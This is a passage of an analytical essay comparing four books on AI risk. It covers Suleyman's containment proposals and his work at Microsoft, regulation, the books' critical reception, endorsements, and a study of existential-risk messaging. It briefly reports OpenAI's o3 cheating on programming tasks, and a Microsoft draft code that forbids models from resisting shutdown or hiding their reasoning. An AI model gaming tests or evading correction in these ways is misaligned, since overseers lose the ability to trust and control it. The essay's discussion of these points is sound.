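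Harari signed because he thought that superintelligence would probably break "the very operating system of human civilization" and that people don't need it. *Nexus* gives a reason to think a ban would be too narrow. The algorithms it describes, which recommend posts, refuse loans and advise judges, are nowhere near superintelligent, so the ban wouldn't cover them.

The institute has moved its focus towards present-day harms. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar American campaign for state and federal rules, and in March it announced it would help Florida train crisis counsellors and collect reports of harm from AI companion apps.

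### The ten steps

Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that regulation is useful but can't contain technology by itself, because regulators move too slowly. *The Coming Wave* therefore ends with ten measures meant to support one another.

| Step | Who must act | What Suleyman wants |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety | Governments and companies | An "Apollo program" for AI safety and biosafety |
| 2. Audits | Developers and outside experts | Checks that the safety measures work |
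| 3. Choke points | Governments | Slower development, for instance through export controls |
| 4. Makers | Critics | Building technology as well as criticizing it |
| 5. Businesses | Companies | A social purpose alongside profit |
| 6. Governments | Governments | Building technology, setting standards and employing experts |
| 7. Alliances | States | Agreements comparable to the nuclear treaties |
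| 8. Culture | Scientists and engineers | Real commitment to containment in their daily work |
| 9. Movements | The public | Organized popular pressure |
| 10. Coherence | Everyone | Making the other nine fit together |

Mitcham and Fuchs, in Issues in Science and Technology, called these proposals the most "provocative and problematic" part of the book and described many of them as naive. They attack the comparison with Apollo by citing the economist Richard Nelson, who asked why a country that could put a man on the moon couldn't lift its own people out of poverty. Everyone could tell whether Apollo had succeeded, but people disagree about what causes poverty and what it would mean to solve it. Mitcham and Fuchs think an international AI safety programme would face the same kind of disagreement. They are right about the politics of AI, but some of the work in the first step, such as screening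 orders for dangerous DNA, is ordinary engineering that more money would help.

They also complain about the word "we", which in these chapters can mean the two authors, engineers, the West or all humanity. Suleyman anticipated this complaint, writing that no "we" capable of acting on technology exists yet and making its creation his ninth step. He is honest about this, but several of the other steps then depend on the ninth, and he has no method for achieving it.

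Diplomatic Courier's *Keeping AIs in Their Box* finds the ten steps "generally sensible" and cites the proposals for more safety researchers and better audits as examples. This can be reconciled with Mitcham and Fuchs's verdict, because most of the steps would do some good on their own, but it is doubtful that together they would produce containment in the strong sense of being able to stop a technology anywhere.

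The third and seventh steps conflict. Export controls can slow a rival because very few companies make the most advanced chips or the machines that print them. The United States began restricting sales to China in October 2022, before *The Coming Wave* came out. But a treaty would need China to join to be useful, and a government that feels its rival is trying to hold it back has less reason to let in inspectors. In his tenth step, Suleyman acknowledges that such measures need to fit together, but he doesn't show how these two could.

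Suleyman knows from experience how hard the fifth step is. *The Coming Wave* describes the years he spent trying to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company", with independent trustees and a duty to society as well as to shareholders. Google never agreed to it. If a founder couldn't persuade one of the richest companies in the world from the inside, other companies probably won't adopt this structure voluntarily either.

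### Suleyman at Microsoft

Suleyman joined Microsoft in March 2024, six months after the book was published, and took most of Inflection's staff with him. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that he ran consumer products such as the Copilot assistant, and that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI limited what else he could do. The companies revised the agreement in October 2025. On 6 November, fifteen days after the call for a prohibition, he announced a superintelligence team.

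Suleyman once called existential risk a "completely bonkers distraction", but in his announcement, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he asks how anybody will control a system designed to keep getting smarter than people. He says that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has a reassuring answer. Because such a system would keep changing, people would have to keep containing and aligning it for ever, and every laboratory and government would have to take part. This is very close to the worry in *Life 3.0* that a machine might not retain its goals.

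Suleyman proposes to avoid the problem by building "humanist superintelligence", systems that are far better than people in particular fields, such as medicine or energy, but have limited autonomy. His main example is a Microsoft system that correctly diagnosed 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for doctors. The comparison overstates the system's advantage because the doctors had to work without colleagues, reference books or search engines.

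A system should be easier to control if it really is specialized. But Microsoft's diagnostic system got its best results by coordinating several copies of OpenAI's o3, a general model that METR caught cheating on programming tasks. The restrictions were in how Microsoft used the model. Another of Suleyman's planned products is an AI companion that would help people learn, organize their lives and think creatively, which doesn't seem like a narrow field. By June 2026, in *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (2026) was announcing seven new models and a "superintelligence lab". He expected the computing power behind the leading models to grow another thousandfold in three years.

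Suleyman has also changed what he means by containment. In *The Coming Wave*, it means society's control over a whole technology. NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* reports a January 2026 post in which he used the word for limits on what a single AI system can do, and argued that these must come before alignment. He wrote that trying to align a system without enforceable limits amounts to "asking nicely". This kind of containment is more achievable because a company can build limits into its own product. But it doesn't restrain other companies, which were the main difficulty in the book.

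In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models, which Suleyman described as a constitution of sorts, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* lists its main rules. A model must not resist correction or shutdown, expand its own goals or hide its reasoning from reviewers, and it must fail at a task rather than break a rule to finish it. Russell's coffee robot would therefore have to leave the coffee undelivered if delivering it meant breaking a rule. Whether a model obeys depends on its training, but Microsoft isn't yet using the code to train any models, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. Microsoft plans to revise the text after a public consultation and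 apply it from 2027.

The draft also forbids models from claiming feelings or legal personhood. Suleyman contrasts this with Anthropic, which tells its model Claude that the company is uncertain whether Claude has interests that deserve moral consideration. Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft AI Chief Warns Giving Artificial Intelligence Sense Of ‘Rights’* reports that he told CNBC such training could make AI behave as if it had rights, and so make it harder to control. Researchers could test this prediction by comparing how models with different training respond to being shut down. His other claim, that the models aren't conscious, goes further than his own company's consultation, which describes the science of AI consciousness as "far from settled".

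### Warning about what he builds

Scott Shapiro pointed out in 2023 that Suleyman was running an AI start-up while warning about AI. The criticism is stronger now that Suleyman runs a superintelligence team at one of the world's largest companies. It is hard to believe he is insincere, since by his own account he was pressing for ethics and safety when he co-founded DeepMind, long before it was useful publicity. The more plausible criticism is that his position affects which remedies he favours. He opposes a moratorium, which would close his laboratory, and supports licences and audits, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one.

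Suleyman's warnings can also help sell Microsoft's Copilot. In an interview with the *Financial Times*, he predicted that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants and other office workers within 12 to 18 months. *AI's superintelligence gamble*, a newsletter post, asks whether he meant that AI would be able to do the tasks or that businesses would have handed them over by then. The difference matters a great deal to accountants, but either prediction would promote Copilot to potential customers.

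Suleyman argues that people who worry about a technology should help to make it. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, he writes "as a builder of these technologies" and argues that nothing else about them will matter unless people can contain them. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission". *If this is how AI is developed*, in Tom's Guide, quotes an essay saying that Microsoft will "happily trade some autonomy for control".

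An example with invented figures shows when this reply works. Suppose a careless company is certain to build the first superintelligence, with a 20% chance of disaster. A careful company, whose chance of disaster would be 10%, then joins in and has an even chance of finishing first. The overall risk falls to 15%. But if the extra competition makes both companies hurry, and their risks rise by half to 30% and 15%, the overall risk becomes 22.5%, which is higher than the original 20%. In this example, the careful company does harm by joining if that raises both risks by more than a third.

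Suleyman concedes in his own announcement that less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely, which is a reason to doubt that Microsoft has an even chance of finishing first. He says that only coordination between companies and governments can solve this. His best defence is therefore his support for binding rules, which would apply to his rivals too. He told CNBC that "regulation is not a nasty, dangerous word" and compared AI developers to carmakers, who have to answer for defective vehicles. He would be more convincing if he named a level of risk at which Microsoft would stop even if its competitors carried on.

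He and Harari, who signed the call for a prohibition, still talk to each other. In November 2026, Microsoft's magazine, The Humanist Review, published a conversation between them titled *On the Eve of Abundance*.

### What governments have adopted

The European Union has gone furthest towards the binding rules that Russell wants. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers still do much of the testing themselves and don't have to prove that a model is safe in Russell's sense. The Act also includes a milder form of Harari's ban, requiring companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious.

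Illinois has passed an audit law, which enacts a version of Suleyman's second step. The value of an audit depends on what the auditor can see. When Microsoft (2026) launched a transparency scheme with more than 40 organizations in November, it acknowledged that existing security controls can't show what happens inside a model or independently check a model's account of its own behaviour. An auditor who has only the company's paperwork and the model's explanations could easily miss the sort of thing o3 did.

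The US federal government has relied on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Microsoft wasn't among the six companies. Suleyman had signed an earlier set of voluntary promises at the White House in July 2023, when he was running Inflection. A few weeks later he published The Coming Wave, which argues that much more is necessary.

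None of this shows that the books changed the law. Mitcham and Fuchs read early moves by the European Parliament and the US Congress as attempts to carry out Suleyman's sixth and seventh steps, but they point only to a resemblance and don't identify anyone involved who had read him. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before *The Coming Wave* or *Nexus* was published. Tegmark's institute lobbied for the Act to cover general-purpose models, but that isn't evidence that *Life 3.0* had an effect.

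The seventh step has made the least progress. The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it sets no limit on how capable a system may be. Without such a limit, a country that restrained its own companies would still have to trust that its rivals were doing the same.

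## How reviewers received the books

Most reviewers recommended these books, including many who doubted the central argument or the remedies. For example, in his 2017 review for *The Wall Street Journal*, Rose called *Life 3.0* lucid and engaging but complained that Tegmark's exercise in imagining futures seemed "divorced from reality". A reviewer can enjoy a clear explanation of AI without believing that machines will take over, so a good review doesn't always mean that the reviewer agreed with the book's conclusion.

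### Complaints about the books as books

Reviewers of *Life 3.0* complained mostly about its speculation and length. Brian Clegg, a science writer reviewing for the website Popular Science Books, gave it three stars out of five and thought it would have worked much better at half the length. Fiction in a science book usually makes him nervous, but he enjoyed the opening story about the Omega team. He found the long list of scenarios dull, and his response to the chapter on the next billion years was "So what?" Kirkus Reviews called the book "expert but often wildly speculative".

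The advertising annoyed two reviewers of Life 3.0. Brian Keating, a physicist writing in Physics Today, would have cut the plugs for the Future of Life Institute, the admiring passages about Elon Musk and the photographs of people discussing AI at dinner. Rose followed Tegmark's invitation to debate the future on a website and found the site full of promotional material for the book.

Reviewers agreed less about whether Tegmark should have taken a position on the futures he describes. Rose objected that he neither refutes nor defends most of them. Steven Poole, in a *Daily Telegraph* review that TimesLIVE ran in shorter form as *Safeguards that'll ensure we survive the rise of superintelligent robots* (2017), praised Tegmark's intellectual modesty and his care in defining terms. It was reasonable to let readers decide which future they should want, since a physicist has no special authority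 on that question. But Tegmark could still have told them which futures he thought likely, because without this they can't easily tell a warning from a thought experiment.

Dan Falk, a science journalist, was happier with the balance. Reviewing the book for Undark (*In ‘Life 3.0,’ Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia — or Dystopia*), he found it more grounded than Tegmark's previous one, about multiple universes, but warned that readers of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* would recognize some of the material.

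*Human Compatible* got a warmer reception in the newspapers. Ian Sample of *The Guardian* called it the most important book on AI that year. James McConnachie, in *The Times*, thought it fascinating but "not quite the popular book that AI urgently needs", because he found the technical parts too difficult and the philosophical ones too easy.

Few other reviewers had trouble with the technical parts. Emma Keith, a group captain in the Royal Air Force, wrote in *Air and Space Power Review* that readers need no technical knowledge, and she kept reading passages aloud to the people around her. Dihal considered the book one of the clearest introductions to the ideas behind AI.

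McConnachie's complaint about the philosophy has more support. The psychotherapist Mark Vernon, in his *Church Times* review, *AI and forgetting being human*, recommended the book to general readers and specialists alike. But Russell writes that people will need to become good at being human, and Vernon found little sense of what that could involve. John Gilbey, who teaches computer science at Aberystwyth University, pointed out in *Times Higher Education* that Russell's last chapter looks to culture, more than technology, to stop people from surrendering their autonomy to machines. If so, this gap matters, because readers need to know what the culture should teach.

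Clegg gave *The Coming Wave* four stars, but only for the parts about AI, and he nearly gave up during the historical chapters. He thought Suleyman promised too much whenever he left his own subject, which Clegg estimated was about half the time. For example, the book celebrates the transformative power of 5G, but Clegg objected that he often can't get 4G. Worley, the US Air Force captain, complained that the book doesn't discuss synthetic biology in detail, while Clegg thought it covered the subject at length but made claims that Suleyman hadn't justified well.

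Trade magazines that advise booksellers and librarians disagreed about the sweeping generalizations in *Nexus*. Publishers Weekly found the historical arguments vague and prone to circular logic, and told readers to take the book with "a heaping dose of salt". Kirkus gave it a starred review and, according to BookBrowse, a site for readers, advised anyone facing the many books on AI to begin with this one. The reviewer in Current's *Harari synthesizes his synthesis in yet another masterwork* (2025) had wondered beforehand how much more Harari had to say, and compared Harari, who now has a team to help him, to a film director.

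Publishers Weekly's sharper criticism is that Harari attacks technology leaders' promises of utopia but takes their predictions of disaster at face value. He could reply that people are more believable when they warn about something they sell. But sellers who warn that AI may soon be strong enough to seize power are also telling investors how strong it is, so they aren't simply speaking against their own interests. In *The New York Times*, Duncan quotes Harari's explanation that he leaves out most of AI's benefits because entrepreneurs already supply enough rosy predictions. This is a fair reason for the omission, but it doesn't show why readers should trust the same people's warnings.

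### Verdicts by field and date

The table covers 24 reviews. It leaves out the four authors' reviews of one another and Poole's later review of *Nexus*. Each verdict summarizes a whole review in one word, and a few could reasonably move up or down a category.

| Book | Reviewer | Outlet | Reviewer's field | Verdict | Chief complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Life 3.0* | Poole | The Daily Telegraph | Journalism | Favourable | People may never agree on which values to give a machine |
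| *Life 3.0* | Rose | The Wall Street Journal | Journalism | Mixed | Tegmark doesn't commit himself on most scenarios |
| *Life 3.0* | Falk | Undark | Science journalism | Favourable | Some familiar material |
| *Life 3.0* | Clegg | Popular Science Books | Science writing | Mixed | Guesswork and length |
| *Life 3.0* | Keating | Physics Today | Physics | Favourable | Too much promotion of Musk and the institute |
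| *Life 3.0* | Hanson | Overcoming Bias | Economics | Critical | Too little argument for a fast takeoff |
| *Life 3.0* | Impett | New Left Review | Digital humanities | Critical | Tries to cover too much, from a doubtful definition of life |
| *Life 3.0* | Unsigned | Kirkus Reviews | Book trade | Mixed | Wild speculation |
| *Life 3.0* | Unsigned | Publishers Weekly | Book trade | Favourable | Wants research on control but thinks control nearly impossible |
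| *Human Compatible* | Leslie | Nature | Ethics | Critical | Inconsistent account of intelligence |
| *Human Compatible* | Dihal | Physics Today | Stories about AI | Mixed | Superintelligence gets attention that present harms need |
| *Human Compatible* | Gilbey | Times Higher Education | Computer science | Favourable | Far from a road map |
| *Human Compatible* | McConnachie | The Times | Journalism | Mixed | Uneven difficulty |
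| *Human Compatible* | Vernon | Church Times | Psychotherapy | Favourable | Little on how to be good at being human |
| *Human Compatible* | Keith | Air and Space Power Review | Royal Air Force | Favourable | None |
| *Human Compatible* | Shah | LessWrong | AI safety | Favourable | A machine may not learn the goal its training is meant to give it |
| *The Coming Wave* | Shapiro | The Guardian | Law and philosophy | Critical | Remedies that nobody could enforce |
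| *The Coming Wave* | Mitcham and Fuchs | Issues in Science and Technology | Philosophy of technology | Critical | Naive remedies |
| *The Coming Wave* | Worley | Air University | US Air Force | Mixed | "Overly alarmist" |
| *The Coming Wave* | Clegg | Popular Science Books | Science writing | Favourable | Weak outside AI |
| *The Coming Wave* | Staff review | BookBrowse | Book recommendations | Favourable | The case for containment isn't reassuring |
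| *Nexus* | Duncan | The New York Times | English literature | Favourable | Takes too long to reach AI |
| *Nexus* | Immerwahr | The Atlantic | History | Critical | Provocative simplifications |
| *Nexus* | Unsigned | Publishers Weekly | Book trade | Critical | Vague and circular arguments |

Academics in the humanities, law and economics wrote eight of these reviews, six of them critical. The three reviewers from physics, computing and AI safety were all favourable. Journalists and science writers wrote six reviews, three favourable and three mixed.

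Philosophers and historians may be quicker to notice weak reasoning about values and the past, which take up much of these books. But scientists who think the subject is silly may also decline to review books about it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, argued against *Human Compatible* in an opinion essay, and if she is counted, the reviewers no longer divide neatly by field. The two military reviewers also disagreed, but they reviewed different books.

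Reviewers seem to have been harsher on the two books published after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Four of the eight reviews of those books were critical, compared with three of the 16 reviews of the first two. This could easily be chance, because if the seven critical reviews were distributed at random among the 24, the last two books would receive at least four of them about 13% of the time. The sample is also tiny, all in English and far from random, and differences between the books could explain the gap. Reviewers often complained about speculation in Tegmark's book and about the remedies in Suleyman's, which proposed ten.

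Clegg reviewed one book from each period, which makes for a better comparison. In his January 2024 review of *The Coming Wave*, he said he had struggled to see the existential threat because he had assumed it meant an AGI taking over the world. Suleyman's idea of an AI that makes a million dollars on Amazon scared him. ChatGPT may have contributed to this change, since he thought the book became more engaging when it turned to language models. But Suleyman also described a different danger from Tegmark's, so it is impossible to tell how much of the change was due to the date and how much to the argument.

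Poole included *Life 3.0* among the *Telegraph*'s best science books of the year in November 2017, and in 2024 he wrote a hostile review of *Nexus* for *The Guardian*. This doesn't mean he had changed his mind about AI, since he already had doubts about Harari in 2017, when his first review of *Life 3.0* called it more reliable than Harari's "peculiar" *Homo Deus*. In the same review he accepted that even a very small chance of an extinction-level catastrophe is worth thinking about, as it is with asteroids. *The Guardian*'s readers could also read a kinder verdict from Killian Fox, who called *Nexus* engrossing.

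### The authors' praise for one another

Each of the four authors has publicly praised at least one of the others' books. Russell reviewed *Life 3.0* for *Nature* in August 2017 and wrote that he was "unlikely to disagree strongly" with its premise. He was already an ally of Tegmark. The two had warned about superintelligence in a 2014 newspaper article written with Stephen Hawking and the physicist Frank Wilczek, and Russell was an adviser to Tegmark's institute. Tegmark later endorsed *Human Compatible* as a must-read, but *Nature* gave that book to Leslie, a sceptic, who disliked it. The journal's choice of reviewers may explain as much of the difference between the two verdicts as the books do.

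Harari's review of *Life 3.0*, published in *The Guardian* in September 2017, is more informative. Gulf News also ran it, as *We are ignoring the AI apocalypse*. Harari praised Tegmark for explaining the main debates without pushing an agenda, and agreed that the danger is AI's competence rather than malice. But he thought Tegmark neglected the combination of AI with biotechnology, which would let computers "hack" people by reading and predicting their feelings. He wrote that, long before superintelligence, "rather crude and dumb AI" would transform society by making choices for people and manipulating what they want, and he imagined an "apocalypse by shopping".

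He also doubted that most readers would join Tegmark in thinking on a cosmic scale, because political systems barely manage to plan for decades, let alone millennia, and voters in 2017 were busy with Donald Trump and Brexit.

Harari judged Tegmark partly by the thesis of his own book, *Homo Deus*, which the newspaper mentioned at the foot of the review. But he was right that crude systems would matter first, since algorithms that recommend posts reached billions of people before anyone built a superintelligence. Biotechnology has mattered less so far, and the AI that beat champion debaters at persuasion in 2026 needed only text.

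Endorsements printed on a book are much weaker evidence than reviews, because publishers ask for them and leave out anything unflattering. A year after Harari and Russell endorsed *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman endorsed *Nexus*. BookBrowse quotes him as saying it makes a compelling case that information networks have always been "the primary driving force shaping human societies". If he meant this literally, it conflicts with his own book, which treats waves of technology as the main force in history. The four American publishers, Knopf, Viking, Crown and Random House, all belong to Penguin Random House, so an author who praised another's book was also helping his own publisher.

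Some endorsers had ties to the authors that their printed descriptions leave out. The website of *The Coming Wave* carries praise from 31 people, including Bill Gates, Eric Schmidt and Reid Hoffman. In June 2023, three months before the book came out, Suleyman's company Inflection AI announced that it had raised $1.3 billion, with all three among the lead investors. The site identifies Hoffman as a co-founder of Inflection, but Gates only as a co-founder of Microsoft and Schmidt only as a former head of Google and an author. Penguin Random House introduces Jaan Tallinn, who praised *Life 3.0*, as a co-founder of Skype, but he also co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark.

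Even endorsers without such ties can be too easily impressed. In his endorsement of *Life 3.0*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson wrote that the next decade could be humanity's best or worst. Six years later he said much the same about *The Coming Wave*, writing that AI and synthetic biology would make the next decade the best or worst in human history.

The four authors may well have been sincere, but they share a subject, a publisher and, in some cases, a campaign, so their endorsements don't independently confirm one another. Keith's enthusiasm for *Human Compatible* is better evidence that a newcomer can follow it than that its arguments are right. A critical review that gives reasons is more useful for judging the arguments than any number of endorsements.

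### Prizes, sales and ratings

*Life 3.0* spent two weeks on *The New York Times*'s general hardcover bestseller list and appeared on its business list in September and October 2017. Barack Obama included it among his favourite books of 2018, and Musk, a donor to Tegmark's institute, recommended it. *Human Compatible* was longlisted for the *Financial Times* and McKinsey business book award in 2019, and *The Coming Wave* was shortlisted for the *Financial Times* award in 2023, but neither won.

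*Nexus* reached number one on *The New York Times*'s bestseller list, according to the publisher's description reproduced by the Social Science Research Council. Harari's earlier fame probably helped. Bestseller lists rank books against others selling that week, so they don't show how many copies people bought or how many people finished them.

Readers' ratings are a little more informative. By March 2026 about 27,700 people had rated *Life 3.0* on Goodreads, giving it an average of 4.0 out of 5. Nearly three quarters gave it four or five stars, compared with Clegg's three. But these people had chosen to read a book about AI and then to rate it. Almost 71,000 others had marked it as a book they wanted to read.

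### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Critics such as Dihal worry that talk of superintelligence distracts from harms that AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons, recruited between February and June 2024.

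One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Other groups read five about either immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep them consistent. Participants then rated statements about what AI could do. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

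The headlines about extinction made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause an existential disaster. On a five-point scale, the average rating rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one person in four moving up one point. On a ten-point scale, it rose by 0.31, but the rise was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

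If these headlines distracted people, their concern about immediate harms should have fallen. The results were mixed.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
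| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

Only one result points towards distraction, and it disappeared when the researchers repeated the measurement with more people. In every group of the third experiment, people thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them.

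*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, concludes from this study that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". That goes too far, because a person can rate every danger highly in a survey, but governments have limited money and time. Suleyman complained in 2023 that talk of existential risk distracted policymakers, and a survey of the public can't show whether he was right. The study also didn't test any of these books. Reading five headlines takes a couple of minutes, and a book of several hundred pages may affect readers differently.

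A good story may affect which risks people discuss. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study from 2022, a humanities scholar said that Tegmark's and Bostrom's books contain "wonderful stories", which make superintelligence easy to talk about. The scholar added that this doesn't mean superintelligence is the greatest risk. This is one person's opinion, but it fits Clegg's review, in which he liked the story of the Omegas best.

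People who believe a warning may still not act on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction haven't produced sustained public mobilization. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see how the threat relates to their own lives. They say concern rises more when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of them work for organizations that run or design campaigns, so they have practical experience but also an interest in how people receive their advice. If they are right, Harari judged Tegmark's readers well in 2017, and his own warnings about fake friends and manipulative bots should move more people than a story about the next billion years.

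Researchers could test this fairly simply by giving some people *Life 3.0*, others *Nexus* and the rest an unrelated book, then questioning all of them months later. The delay would matter because the effects of persuasion can fade, as Hackenburg and colleagues found with AI.
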